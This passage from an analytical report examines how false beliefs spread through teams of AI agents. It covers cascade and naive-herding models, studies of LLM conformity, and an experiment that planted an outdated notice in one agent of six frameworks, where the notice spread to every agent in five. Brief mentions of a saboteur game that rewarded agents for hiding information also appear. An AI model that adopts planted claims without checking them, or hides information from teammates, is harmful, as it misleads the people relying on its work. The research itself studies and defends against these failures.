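An incident can also show how an error spread if the records are good enough. The Heifer case is strong evidence because Tekofsky could compare the charity's replies with Sonnet's reasoning, the chat, Opus 4.1's memory and the outgoing emails. Sonnet's denied confession is weaker evidence because Kozobarich doesn't explain why the other agents couldn't find the message.

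Counting published incidents would overstate the failure rate, because people are more likely to report failures than successes. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 checks and 1% of them fail. If observers report half of the ten failures but only one in a hundred of the successes, readers will see about five failures and ten successes, and the failure rate will appear to be a third.

The settings also make some failures more likely. The researchers in *Agents of Chaos* were trying to cause trouble, and the saboteur game rewarded agents for hiding things from one another. A company whose agents process invoices would face less deception, though its agents might also be less alert to it. Models also change quickly, and the ones that wrote the Heifer emails are more than a year old, so even an exact failure rate for them might not apply to current models.

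An incident also cannot show what a single agent would have done with the same information. The puzzle emails offer a rough comparison for the Heifer case, but they concerned a different product and went to different people. To measure the effect of communication, researchers would need to give many groups the same false statement, record which agents read it and which later relied on it, and compare them with agents that read the statement but could not talk to one another.

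## The information cascade model for agents that read earlier entries

The agents in these incidents often misread evidence or forgot where it came from. But a group can also settle on a false answer when every member reasons correctly from what it can see. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in 1992. In their models, people choose one after another, and each person sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. An agent that reads conclusions in a shared record is in much the same position. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on the idea.

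### Why the third agent ignores its own evidence

Suppose a team of agents has to find out whether a software update caused a server fault. Before anyone investigates, the probability that it did is 50%, which is called the prior. Each agent in turn reads the log of a different server, and each log points to the right answer with probability q = 0.7. The answer an agent's log points to is its private signal, because no other agent sees that log. The agent combines this signal with the entries already in the record to get an updated probability, called the posterior. It then records the more likely answer. If the two answers are equally likely, it records the one its own log points to.

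The calculation is easiest in odds. A log that points to "yes" multiplies the odds on "yes" by 7/3 (0.7 divided by 0.3), and a log that points to "no" multiplies them by 3/7.

The update is harmless, but the first two logs happen to be misleading. The first agent's log points to "yes", so its posterior is 70% and it writes "yes". The second agent can infer from this entry what the first log showed. Its own log also points to "yes", which brings the odds to 49 to 9, a probability of 84.5%, so it writes "yes" too. If its log had pointed to "no", the two signals would have cancelled out, and it would have followed its own log and written "no". Its entry therefore reveals which way its log pointed.

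The third agent reads two "yes" entries, so it is 84.5% sure of "yes" before it opens its log. The log favors "no", but that cancels only one of the two logs behind the entries. The agent is still 70% sure of "yes", so it writes "yes". It would have written the same if its log had agreed, so later agents can't infer anything about the log from its entry. The fourth agent can work this out, so it disregards the third entry. This puts it in the same position as the third agent, and it writes "yes" as well, as does every agent after it.

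An information cascade is a sequence of decisions in which each newcomer follows earlier choices regardless of its own evidence. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) applies the idea to agents that compare items in pairs and describes a history of choices that keeps growing while its "informational tallies freeze".

In Banerjee's version, the possible answers form a continuous range, and an agent is rewarded only for choosing the exact right one. An agent may have no signal, or it may have a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise, and it can't tell which. Because an earlier agent's answer might be exactly right, copying it is better than choosing a value close to it, and the group can settle on a wrong answer. Searching for the one faulty line in a program has a similar structure.

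### How often the group ends up wrong

In the server example, a cascade begins once one answer leads by two entries. Take the entries in pairs. With probability (1 − q)², or 9%, both logs mislead and a wrong cascade begins. With probability q², or 49%, both are right and a correct cascade begins. In the remaining 42% of cases the two entries disagree and cancel out, and the next agent is back where the first one started. If w is the probability of ending in a wrong cascade, then

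w = (1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q)w

and therefore

w = (1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%.

The number of agents does not appear in the formula. The probability that a cascade has begun after ten entries is 98.7%, so the thousandth agent is hardly more likely to be right than the twentieth.

Reading the record still helps, because an agent with only its own log would be wrong 30% of the time. But the group does much worse than it would if the agents read their logs separately and then voted. The majority would then be wrong about 9.9% of the time with nine agents and about 1.7% of the time with 25.

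The result depends on how agents break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues mostly assume that an undecided agent tosses a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 24.7%. The second agent then sometimes copies the first only because of the toss, and the third can't tell when this has happened. An agent that slightly overrates its own evidence would follow that evidence instead of tossing a coin, so its bias would help the agents after it.

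Who writes first also matters. Suppose everyone knows that the first agent's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. A second agent whose signal points to a different answer will now defer to the first, and so will all the others. The group is wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice as often as before, because one member was slightly better. A team that lets its strongest model write first takes this risk if that model is only a little stronger. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest.

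### Conclusions and evidence in a record

The cascade depends on agents recording only their conclusions. If each agent also recorded what it saw in its log, the 25th agent could weigh the evidence from all 25 logs and would be wrong only 1.7% of the time, the same error rate as a majority vote of 25 agents working separately.

A record of conclusions can hide strong evidence against them. Suppose the first two logs point to "yes" and the next seven all point to "no". The record still contains nine "yes" entries, but anyone who could see the nine logs would put the probability of "yes" at 1.4%.

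However, the agents in the cascade are well calibrated. They know that only two entries carry any information, and they are 84.5% sure of an answer that is right 84.5% of the time. This makes a cascade easy to break. If one agent writes, "My log points to no," the next agent is only 70% sure of the cascade's answer before it consults its own log. If that log also points to "no", its confidence falls to 50%, so it follows its own log and writes "no". *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) points out that a cascade can also break when some members ignore the record and act on their own signal alone, even if the others don't know which members these are. A team could therefore benefit from a few agents that report before reading the record.

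Agents may not need to record all their evidence, since a probability can be enough. If the third agent had written "yes, 70%", a reader could have inferred that its log supported "no", because a log supporting "yes" would have made the agent 93% sure. More generally, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that no cascade forms when choices always respond to small differences in private evidence. A yes-or-no entry can't always reflect such small differences.

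But probabilities are enough only for some problems. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) compares two. In the first, agents monitored a machine, and their readings were independent given its state. Combining the agents' probabilities by Bayes' rule, with a correction for shared evidence, gave exactly the right answer for all 32 possible patterns of readings. In the second, which was about compatibility, combined probabilities gave 44 correct predictions out of 60, whereas a language model that received the underlying specifications got all 60 right. Two of the three models tested had reported their own probabilities perfectly, so the errors came from sharing only probabilities. For example, an agent that has seen only a plug and another that has seen only a socket might each honestly report a 50% chance that they fit, but no calculation with those two numbers can show whether they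 do.

### Readers who count copies as evidence

The cascade model assumes that readers know which entries carry information. Eyster and Rabin studied people who don't know this and treat each earlier choice as if it reflected only the chooser's own evidence. They called the result naive herding.

Suppose four entries restate one source that is right 70% of the time. Together they justify 70% confidence in the claim, but a reader who treats them as four independent reports multiplies the odds by 7/3 four times and gets about 30 to 1, or 97%.

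The mistake compounds when naive readers also write entries. Suppose each agent in the server-log example records its probability, and the first two logs point to "yes" and all later ones to "no". If belief is counted in logs, one log's worth of belief in "yes" is 70% and two logs' worth is 84.5%. The first agent records one log's worth and the second records two. The third adds these to get three, subtracts one for its own log and also records two. The fourth adds the three earlier entries to get five, subtracts one and records four, which is 97%. The fifth records eight, or 99.9%. The five logs, two for "yes" and three for "no", justify a belief in "yes" of only 30%. A careful reader could have worked out from the recorded probabilities which answer each log pointed to, but in this example that extra detail did not protect the naive readers.

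Naive herding is harder to undo than a cascade among careful agents because the group's confidence keeps growing, and one contrary log makes little difference to an agent that is 99.9% sure.

Some language models count copies of a report as additional evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI six reports about a hidden fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt explained how the reports arose, so the correct posterior could be calculated exactly. When the three reports from a source were pure copies, they should have counted as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of about 2.9 independent reports. Starting from even odds, that would move its belief to about 86%, when the correct figure was 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the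 correct weights almost exactly as the dependence between reports changed. GPT-6 Luna made a different error, staying too close to the prior.

To keep agents from counting a source more than once, Shao and colleagues told them to use only the earliest report from each source. The instruction helped Haiku when the later reports were copies but hurt it when the reports shared a source and had independent errors. In the second case, it also hurt the two strongest models, which had been nearly perfect. They obeyed it in all 744 cases, discarded good evidence and had a typical error of about 21 percentage points. An agent therefore needs to know how far an entry's errors depend on those of the others, not just the name of its source.

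Some models don't use this information even when they have it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports an experiment with news claims about invented people. Two locally run models accepted far more false claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, and a note that the copies shared a source made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims once it had the note, but with three copies it called 90% of them false. The evidence did not support that either, because a claim from one unknown source may well be true. When allowed to answer "unsure", Gemini did so every time.

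### Jain and Krishnamurthy's theorem

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, prove that a sequence of agents built from language models will herd, meaning that from some point on they all take the same action. In each agent, a language model reduces a text to one of a fixed set of observations, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". A separate program then combines this observation with the group's shared belief by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the lowest expected loss.

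The theorem assumes a fixed fact with finitely many possible values, and finitely many possible observations and actions. Each agent keeps its observation private but makes its action public, and later agents know how reliable the observations are. Under these assumptions, the shared belief stops changing after a finite number of agents, with probability 1, and every later agent takes the same action.

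The proof uses the martingale convergence theorem. A belief that follows Bayes' rule has no predictable drift, and since it must stay between 0 and 1, it has to settle eventually. It can settle only where actions reveal nothing about private observations, because otherwise each action moves it by a noticeable amount. If observations are right 80% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the agents learn from one another only while the shared belief is between 20% and 80%.

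Sharing some evidence does not prevent herding. In a second version of the theorem, each agent passes its observation to a fixed number of the agents after it, which use the observation instead of the corresponding action, and the agents still herd with probability 1. This result depends on the fixed limit, because agents that could see every past observation would keep learning.

Jain and Krishnamurthy illustrate the result with agents that use Mixtral-8x7B to decide whether a person is spreading hate speech. They measured the model's observations as 80% accurate and show two runs with different priors. Both runs ended in cascades, and in one of them the agents settled on the wrong answer.

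The theorem gives no general limit on how long herding takes. A herd can also be right, as it is 84.5% of the time in the server example. The theorem covers only agents with that separate program for applying Bayes' rule. An ordinary agent that reads a record and writes a reply might give earlier entries too much or too little weight, and either would change the result.

The same work describes how an agent can double count its own evidence. An agent contributes an observation to the shared belief, later reads the updated belief as if it were new, and adds the observation again. Jain and Krishnamurthy call this data incest. They also remark that one agent with a limited context can behave like a sequence of separate agents, because it may keep its earlier conclusions after losing the text they came from.

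### Tests with language models

In the classroom version of the cascade experiment, students take turns drawing a ball from an urn and announcing a guess about the urn's majority colour. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tests nine models on a similar task that replaces the urn with stories. In the medical story, the model receives one symptom as its private signal and reads the diagnoses of one to three other clinicians. The prompt states how accurate the symptom and the diagnoses are.

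When three pieces of evidence split two to one, the models chose the better-supported answer 94% of the time in the medical and legal stories and 85% of the time in the investment story. The researchers also estimated how much weight the models gave to each kind of evidence, where a weight of 1 is correct.

| Story | Accuracy of each signal | Weight on own signal | Weight on each adviser | Chose own signal when the evidence cancelled out |
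|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |

The models were too cautious with good evidence and relied too much on advisers when all the evidence was poor. The paper interprets the legal result as something like social pressure under uncertainty. But the effect on belief is modest. A weight of 1.55 on an adviser who is right 55% of the time moves a belief from 50% to about 58%, when the correct belief would be 55%. The legal story also had a different subject from the others, so its weak signals may not be the only cause of the result.

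Trading experiments suggest the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment that other economists had run with 32 financial professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

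In one treatment, the market price fully reflects earlier trades, so a trader should always follow its own signal. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the other, the price responds too slowly, so following the crowd is sometimes profitable. The models had such opportunities in 37% of their decisions and never took one. The professionals followed the crowd profitably in 4% of their decisions.

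The models' explanations suggest why. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30 on average. That is correct for a trader who knows nothing else, but the model ignored the earlier trades, which raised the figure to 83. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on optimal decisions, profitable herding rose to 47% of decisions, so the models could use the history but needed a prompt to do it.

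The colours of the signals affected these models' decisions, so the models weren't simply more rational than people. They followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 51% of the time when the colours were reversed. In that case, they did the opposite of what both signals indicated in a quarter of decisions.

Another experiment shows a failure earlier in the process. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), four simulated customers decided in turn whether to buy a product with a delivery delay, and some of them knew whether it was good. The payoffs determined the right choice for these informed customers, but some models chose inconsistently, so later customers could learn little from those purchases. In the cascade model, by contrast, the first two entries always reveal what their authors saw.

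Results on herding therefore depend heavily on the task. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, contrasts the trading result with another study in which models copied analysts' ratings. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues found strong herding among agents that saw how many others had recommended a song. The difference may be because models readily use a stated opinion or a visible count but often fail to work out what a series of trades implies. If so, written conclusions in a shared record should influence them more than the trading experiments suggest. Most of the models in the medical and trading experiments are more than a year old.

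### Where real agents depart from the model

An agent in the cascade model gets one signal and can't look for more. A real agent can open the documentation or run a test, and whether it should depends on how accurate the check is. At the start of a cascade, the third agent is 84.5% sure, and another log that is right 70% of the time could not change its answer, so the agent has no reason to read the log if doing so takes any effort. A check that is right 95% of the time would cut its chance of error from 15.5% to 5%. Agents that must spend effort to get evidence may therefore cascade more readily than agents that receive it without effort, unless they have a check that is clearly more reliable than the record seems to be.

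Entries in a real record usually include reasons for their verdicts. These reasons can expose a mistake or reveal that two entries have the same source, but they can also persuade later agents to accept a mistake. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that more capable models write more authoritative explanations, which makes it harder for later agents to dissent. It reports that large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors as they passed decisions on. Similar models might agree that often without influencing one another, but the low correction rate is worrying either way.

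A real agent also may not use everything it reads. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) criticises the classical theory for assuming that it does, and distinguishes the entries an agent has seen from those that influence it. An agent might overlook the single log that would have broken a cascade, or the early entries that would have started one.

Finally, the calculations above assume independent signals, but different language models often make the same mistakes. If the errors of the first two agents have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are wrong rises from 9% to 19.5%. Recording the evidence also helps less, because 25 agents that misread their logs in the same way will all record the same mistake. Wang (2026) observes in *AI in Information Cascades* that runs of identical recommendations become more likely as financial analysts increasingly rely on one AI signal instead of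 separate evidence.

Agents that run on the same model may also be more likely to adopt each other's errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they were already inclined to give. An agent that reads a false entry is likely to have that inclination if the entry's author runs on the same model.

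## Herding on a visible tally

Agents can use a running count of endorsements more easily than the series of earlier trades in the trading experiments. In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues published a large test of how language models respond to such a count. All 13 models herded, meaning that agents moved towards the choices they saw others make. Most herded more than people had in a similar experiment, and their groups recovered less reliably from a poor start.

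### From Music Lab to 168,480 agents

The test follows Music Lab, a study of people. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then with the most downloaded at the top. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

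Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs with the music generator Suno, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The agents got only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It read all 48 titles and picked exactly four, then read the lyrics of those four and answered yes or no to whether it would recommend each song to others. Every yes added one to the song's count before the next agent began. These agents were much simpler than the ones in the AI Village, because each answered only two prompts and had no tools, no memory and no messages from other agents.

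Every model had 17 worlds:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order and no counts.
- In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw the current counts both when they picked songs and when they judged them. The titles were still in random order.
- In eight strong-influence worlds, also of 720 agents each, the most recommended songs came first as well.

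That makes 12,960 agents per model. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The other eight were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next 80B.

### Divergence and unpredictability

Both main measures are calculated from a song's market share, its fraction of all recommendations in a world. If song i receives rᵢ of the R recommendations in world w, its share is p_w(i) = rᵢ / R. Its share in the independent world, p_ind(i), serves as the measure of its appeal to that model's agents.

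Divergence measures how far a world has moved from independent judgement. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

D = Σᵢ p_w(i) log [p_w(i) / p_ind(i)]

The divergence is zero when the shares in the two worlds match. The researchers first add half a recommendation to every song, because the formula breaks down if a song has none in the independent world. For scale, if independent agents liked all 48 songs equally but an influence world spread its recommendations evenly over only 15 of them, the divergence would be log(48/15), or about 1.16 with natural logarithms.

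Unpredictability measures how much the outcome varies between worlds that start out the same. For one song, it is the average gap in market share over all pairs of worlds:

uᵢ = average of |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)| over all pairs of worlds j and k

The overall figure, U, is the average of uᵢ over all songs. Suppose there are two songs and three worlds, and song A gets 80% of the recommendations in one world, 60% in another and 10% in the third. The gaps are 20, 50 and 70 percentage points, which average 46.7. Song B gets the rest of the recommendations, so its gaps are the same, and U is 0.467. If A's shares had been 52%, 51% and 50%, U would have been only 0.013.

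A group can score high on divergence and low on unpredictability. If visible counts pushed every world towards the same few songs, all the worlds would differ from the independent one but resemble each other. High unpredictability means that chance events early in a world's history affected which songs became popular.

### How closely the agents followed the counts

The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because human divergence rose proportionally more. Sorting the list raised the models' average divergence by roughly two thirds, so human divergence must have risen nearly fourfold.

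People tend to choose items near the top of a list. Most of the models showed little of this tendency when the order was random. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites an experiment by Hogg and Lerman in which an item's position had twice the effect of social influence. The weak-influence worlds are therefore the better test of the count's effect alone, and the gap between models and people was widest in those worlds.

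Models without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while that of Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model, was more than eight times that figure.

Unpredictability (U) under strong influence averaged 0.0239 across the 13 models, which looks small because an average song has only about 2% of the market. Multiplying U by half the number of songs gives the share of one world's recommendations that would have to go to different songs to match another world. That share is 57%, compared with 7% for two random halves of the independent world. The same model judging the same songs therefore gave nearly the same answer twice when its agents worked alone, but very different answers when they could see a count. Three of the reasoning models,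 GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence, but none were under weak influence.

Hashemi and colleagues also correlated songs' shares among the first 30 agents in each world with their shares among all later agents. They compared this correlation with the one between a song's appeal and its final share.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
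|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models (mean) | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Other models (mean) | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Early and late agents share the same tastes, so later popularity could correlate strongly with the first 30 agents' choices even without herding. But if shared taste explained the correlation, appeal should predict later popularity about as well as early choices do. Early choices predicted it better than appeal in every model under strong influence, and in every model except GPT-5 under weak influence. In Gemma 3 4B's strong-influence worlds, appeal predicted almost nothing, and the first 30 agents effectively determined the ranking for the other 690.

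The human figure of 0.316 probably exaggerates people's independence. According to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, participants in the experiment's influence worlds downloaded an average of 1.2 songs each, so 30 of them made about 36 downloads spread over 48 songs, which is too small a sample to predict much. By comparison, 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations.

The two experiments differ in other ways. People listened to music, while the agents read lyrics. People also chose how many songs to try, and they averaged close to four, but the median was only one. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a rough benchmark and say that a matched experiment with people is still needed. Design differences are unlikely to explain all of the ninefold difference under weak influence, but the exact ratio means little.

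### Why human groups recovered

A group can correct an early lead for an inferior option even when its members are heavily influenced by earlier choices. According to *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), the group stays with the inferior option only if agents pick it at least as often as they see their predecessors did. Suppose only 15% of people prefer option A, but by chance 95% of the early choices are for A. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's choices, about 55% of them choose A. That is still a majority but far below 95%, so A's lead shrinks. Once this later group is as large as the early one, A's overall share is 75%, the next group chooses it 45% of the time, and the lead continues to shrink.

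Van de Rijt tested for this by splitting the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half and correlating each half with the ranking in the independent world. If the later half matches better, the group is correcting itself. Hashemi and colleagues applied the same test to both sets of data. The human groups corrected themselves in 15 of 16 worlds, with the average correlation rising from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among the language models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away from it, and under strong influence the changes averaged close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues call these lasting departures "runaway cascades". The term is looser than "information cascade", because an agent in a runaway cascade may still give its own judgement some weight.

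An average change near zero is a much worse result for Gemma 3 4B than for GPT-5. Under strong influence, the correlation between popularity and appeal was only 0.118 in Gemma's worlds, while in GPT-5's it was already 0.815, so there was less to correct. The worlds ended after 720 agents, and a longer run might have shown some recovery.

People have recovered even from false counts. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up to Music Lab, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking partway through, so that the most downloaded song appeared at the bottom with the lowest count. Most songs' false popularity became partly real. But van de Rijt reanalysed the two worlds with reversed counts and found that, among the second half of participants, the original favourite got more downloads than the song it had swapped places with, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. Hashemi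 and colleagues didn't plant false counts, so their results don't show how well agents would recover from them.

van de Rijt's own experiment suggests when recovery fails. He gave 3,457 people seven choices between two options, with a fake lead of about 93% for the less appealing one. The better option eventually won all seven. In another version, people could choose an option only if at least one of two randomly selected predecessors had chosen it, and in two of the seven cases the group got stuck on the worse option. People couldn't correct the mistake because most of them never saw the alternative.

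The language-model experiment has a milder version of this problem. An agent reads the lyrics of four songs, so it can't recommend any of the other 44, however good they are. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs, divergence under strong influence fell in all 13 models, from an average of 1.19 to 0.75. Unpredictability fell less, from 0.0239 to 0.0201. Reading more songs helped, but the agents still gave too much weight to the counts or to songs that an early lead had brought to their attention. Making the models' sampling less random didn't help, and average divergence among the eight models without reasoning rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75.

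### Capability and newer models

More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared their results with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning and other tasks. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence, where −1 would mean that every higher-scoring model diverged less. It was −0.55 under weak influence, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Higher-scoring models were also less unpredictable relative to their own independent baselines, with correlations of −0.73 and −0.72.

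The effects of capability and reasoning are hard to separate with only 13 models, because the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others averaged 11. DeepSeek-R1 provides some evidence that reasoning helps by itself. It scored 19, lower than Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but diverged less than either under strong influence. However, GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model that also scored 19, diverged more than at least one model without reasoning. Reasoning also did not make the agents ignore the counts, since DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in every one of its reasoning logs.

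Stronger models have appeared since the experiment, in which the highest scorer on the index was Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 48. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) uses the same version of the index and gives scores of 61 for GPT-6 Astra and 66 for Claude Fable 5.1. Both models have since been succeeded, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a revised scale.

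If the trend continues, these models should herd less on the same task. Hashemi and colleagues expect this for simple tasks, but think that harder tasks, persuasive messages or rewards for conformity could make capable models herd again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a reason for caution, because under weak influence the choices of its first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.947 with later choices, one of the highest in the experiment.

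### From songs to facts

Following the count wasn't clearly a mistake in this task. The prompt asked agents whether they would recommend a song to others, and the number of earlier recommendations is some evidence of what others like. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those recommendations were responses to the count. An agent that needs to know a payment service's request limit can get better evidence by testing the service.

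The independent world is also a weaker standard for facts than for songs. With songs, agents' independent choices define appeal, so a return to the independent ranking counts as correction. But if most agents misread a document in the same way, their independent majority is wrong, and a group that returned to it would pass the self-correction test while settling on an error. Each population in the experiment ran on a single model, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Even without counts, the agents' recommendations were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads. On a scale where 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean that one song gets every choice, the models averaged 0.446 and people 0.187.

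The effect on attention should carry over more directly. A memory store that ranks entries by how often agents have used or confirmed them resembles the strong-influence list. Agents that open only the top few results will confirm some of those, which keeps them at the top, and will never confirm a correct entry further down. Sorting by date or relevance would break this loop, as would hiding the tally until an agent has recorded its own judgement.

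Measuring unpredictability is also useful for factual questions, because a designer can do it without knowing the right answer. If several runs of a team from the same documents reach conflicting conclusions, at least some of the conclusions are wrong, and early entries may be deciding the outcome. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that a conclusion is right, since agents with the same misconception would also agree.

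The song agents saw numbers without reasons, but explanations can also mislead a group, even when the question has a right answer. In *POIROT* (2026), teams of agents vote on which member caused a failure, either independently or after reading one another's self-assessments. Unanimous votes were more common when agents read the self-assessments first, in all nine combinations of model and task. On a simulated trading team running on a DeepSeek model, unanimous votes rose from none to 55% of cases, while accuracy fell by 49 percentage points. On a rehabilitation team with a DeepSeek model, accuracy fell by only about five points.

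In the trading team, many agents blamed the same colleague, the Fundamentals Analyst. An agent that read their assessments would often add the analyst to its vote while keeping the real culprit, so the analyst collected as much support as the culprit and the committee blamed the wrong agent. With the smaller of two GPT-OSS models, the share of individual votes that were exactly right rose from 31% to 35% after the agents read the assessments, but the committee's accuracy fell by about 13 points. The agents that still made mistakes now blamed the same colleague, so their errors no longer cancelled out.

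## One false notice planted in six agent frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues tracked a false claim, whereas the song agents' choices were partly a matter of taste. They gave one agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, like one left behind in old project files. They repeated the experiment in six frameworks, the software packages that developers use to connect agents into teams. In five of the six, every agent ended up adopting the notice.

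### How the six teams passed text along

Each team had three or four agents, with roles such as product manager, engineer and reviewer. The frameworks differ in what each agent can read.

LangChain's agents form a one-way chain in which each agent works once, in a fixed order, and reads what the agents before it have written. MetaGPT, the simulated software company with a common message pool, also works in stages, but its later roles read several earlier documents instead of only the latest.

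In a star, everything passes through a coordinator, or hub. CrewAI's manager gives orders to the workers, collects their results and gives new ones. Its reviewer is one of the workers and does not read the other workers' original messages. LangGraph's supervisor activates one worker at a time, so its reviewer runs a check only when the supervisor activates it.

In a mesh, every agent reads every message. AutoGen runs a group chat in which the conversation so far determines which agent speaks next. CAMEL's agents play roles, such as task giver and assistant coder, in a dialogue that all of them can see.

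Xie and colleagues put the notice in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. At each step, they logged which agents carried it forward, not counting any that mentioned it only to reject it.

| Framework | Arrangement | Agents | Average share adopting by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
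| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

The 100% figures have a standard deviation of zero, so those frameworks didn't stop the notice in any run. LangChain's results have a standard deviation of 22 points, which suggests that it sometimes stopped the notice partway.

In the chains, the notice spread one agent at a time. In the stars, coverage jumped once the hub passed the notice to its workers. In the meshes, the notice spread in fewer than three steps, though with only three agents it could hardly have taken more.

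The reviewers did not reliably help. Comparing the code with the design is no cross-check on the notice if both follow it.

The researchers' count may include agents that repeated the notice without relying on it, and miss agents that relied on it without repeating it.

### A rule for adoption, round by round

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with two numbers. Transmission, β, is the probability that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. Recovery, δ, is the probability that such an agent drops the claim in one round, by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking outside evidence.

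Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. It can hold the claim in the next round in two ways. It may hold the claim already and keep it, which has probability (1 − δ)sᵢ(t). Or it may not hold the claim yet and adopt it from at least one of the agents it reads. Agent j holds the claim with probability sⱼ(t) and passes it on with probability β, so it fails to pass it on with probability 1 − βsⱼ(t). If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is the product of these terms. This gives

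sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over every agent j that agent i reads.

In an example mesh of four agents with β = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, only one agent holds the claim at the start.

| Round | First agent | Each of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 85% | 69% | 73% |
| 3 | 86% | 82% | 83% |

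In round 2, for example, each of the other three agents reads one agent that holds the claim with probability 90% and two that hold it with probability 40%. All three fail to pass it on with probability (1 − 0.36)(1 − 0.16)², or 45%, so an agent that doesn't already hold the claim adopts it with probability 55%. Its new probability of holding it is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.69. Growth slows as fewer agents remain to persuade, and the average levels off at about 88%.

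To find out whether a small error will grow, assume that every sᵢ is close to zero. The term in square brackets is then roughly β times the sum of the sⱼ. If the matrix A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere, the rule becomes

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

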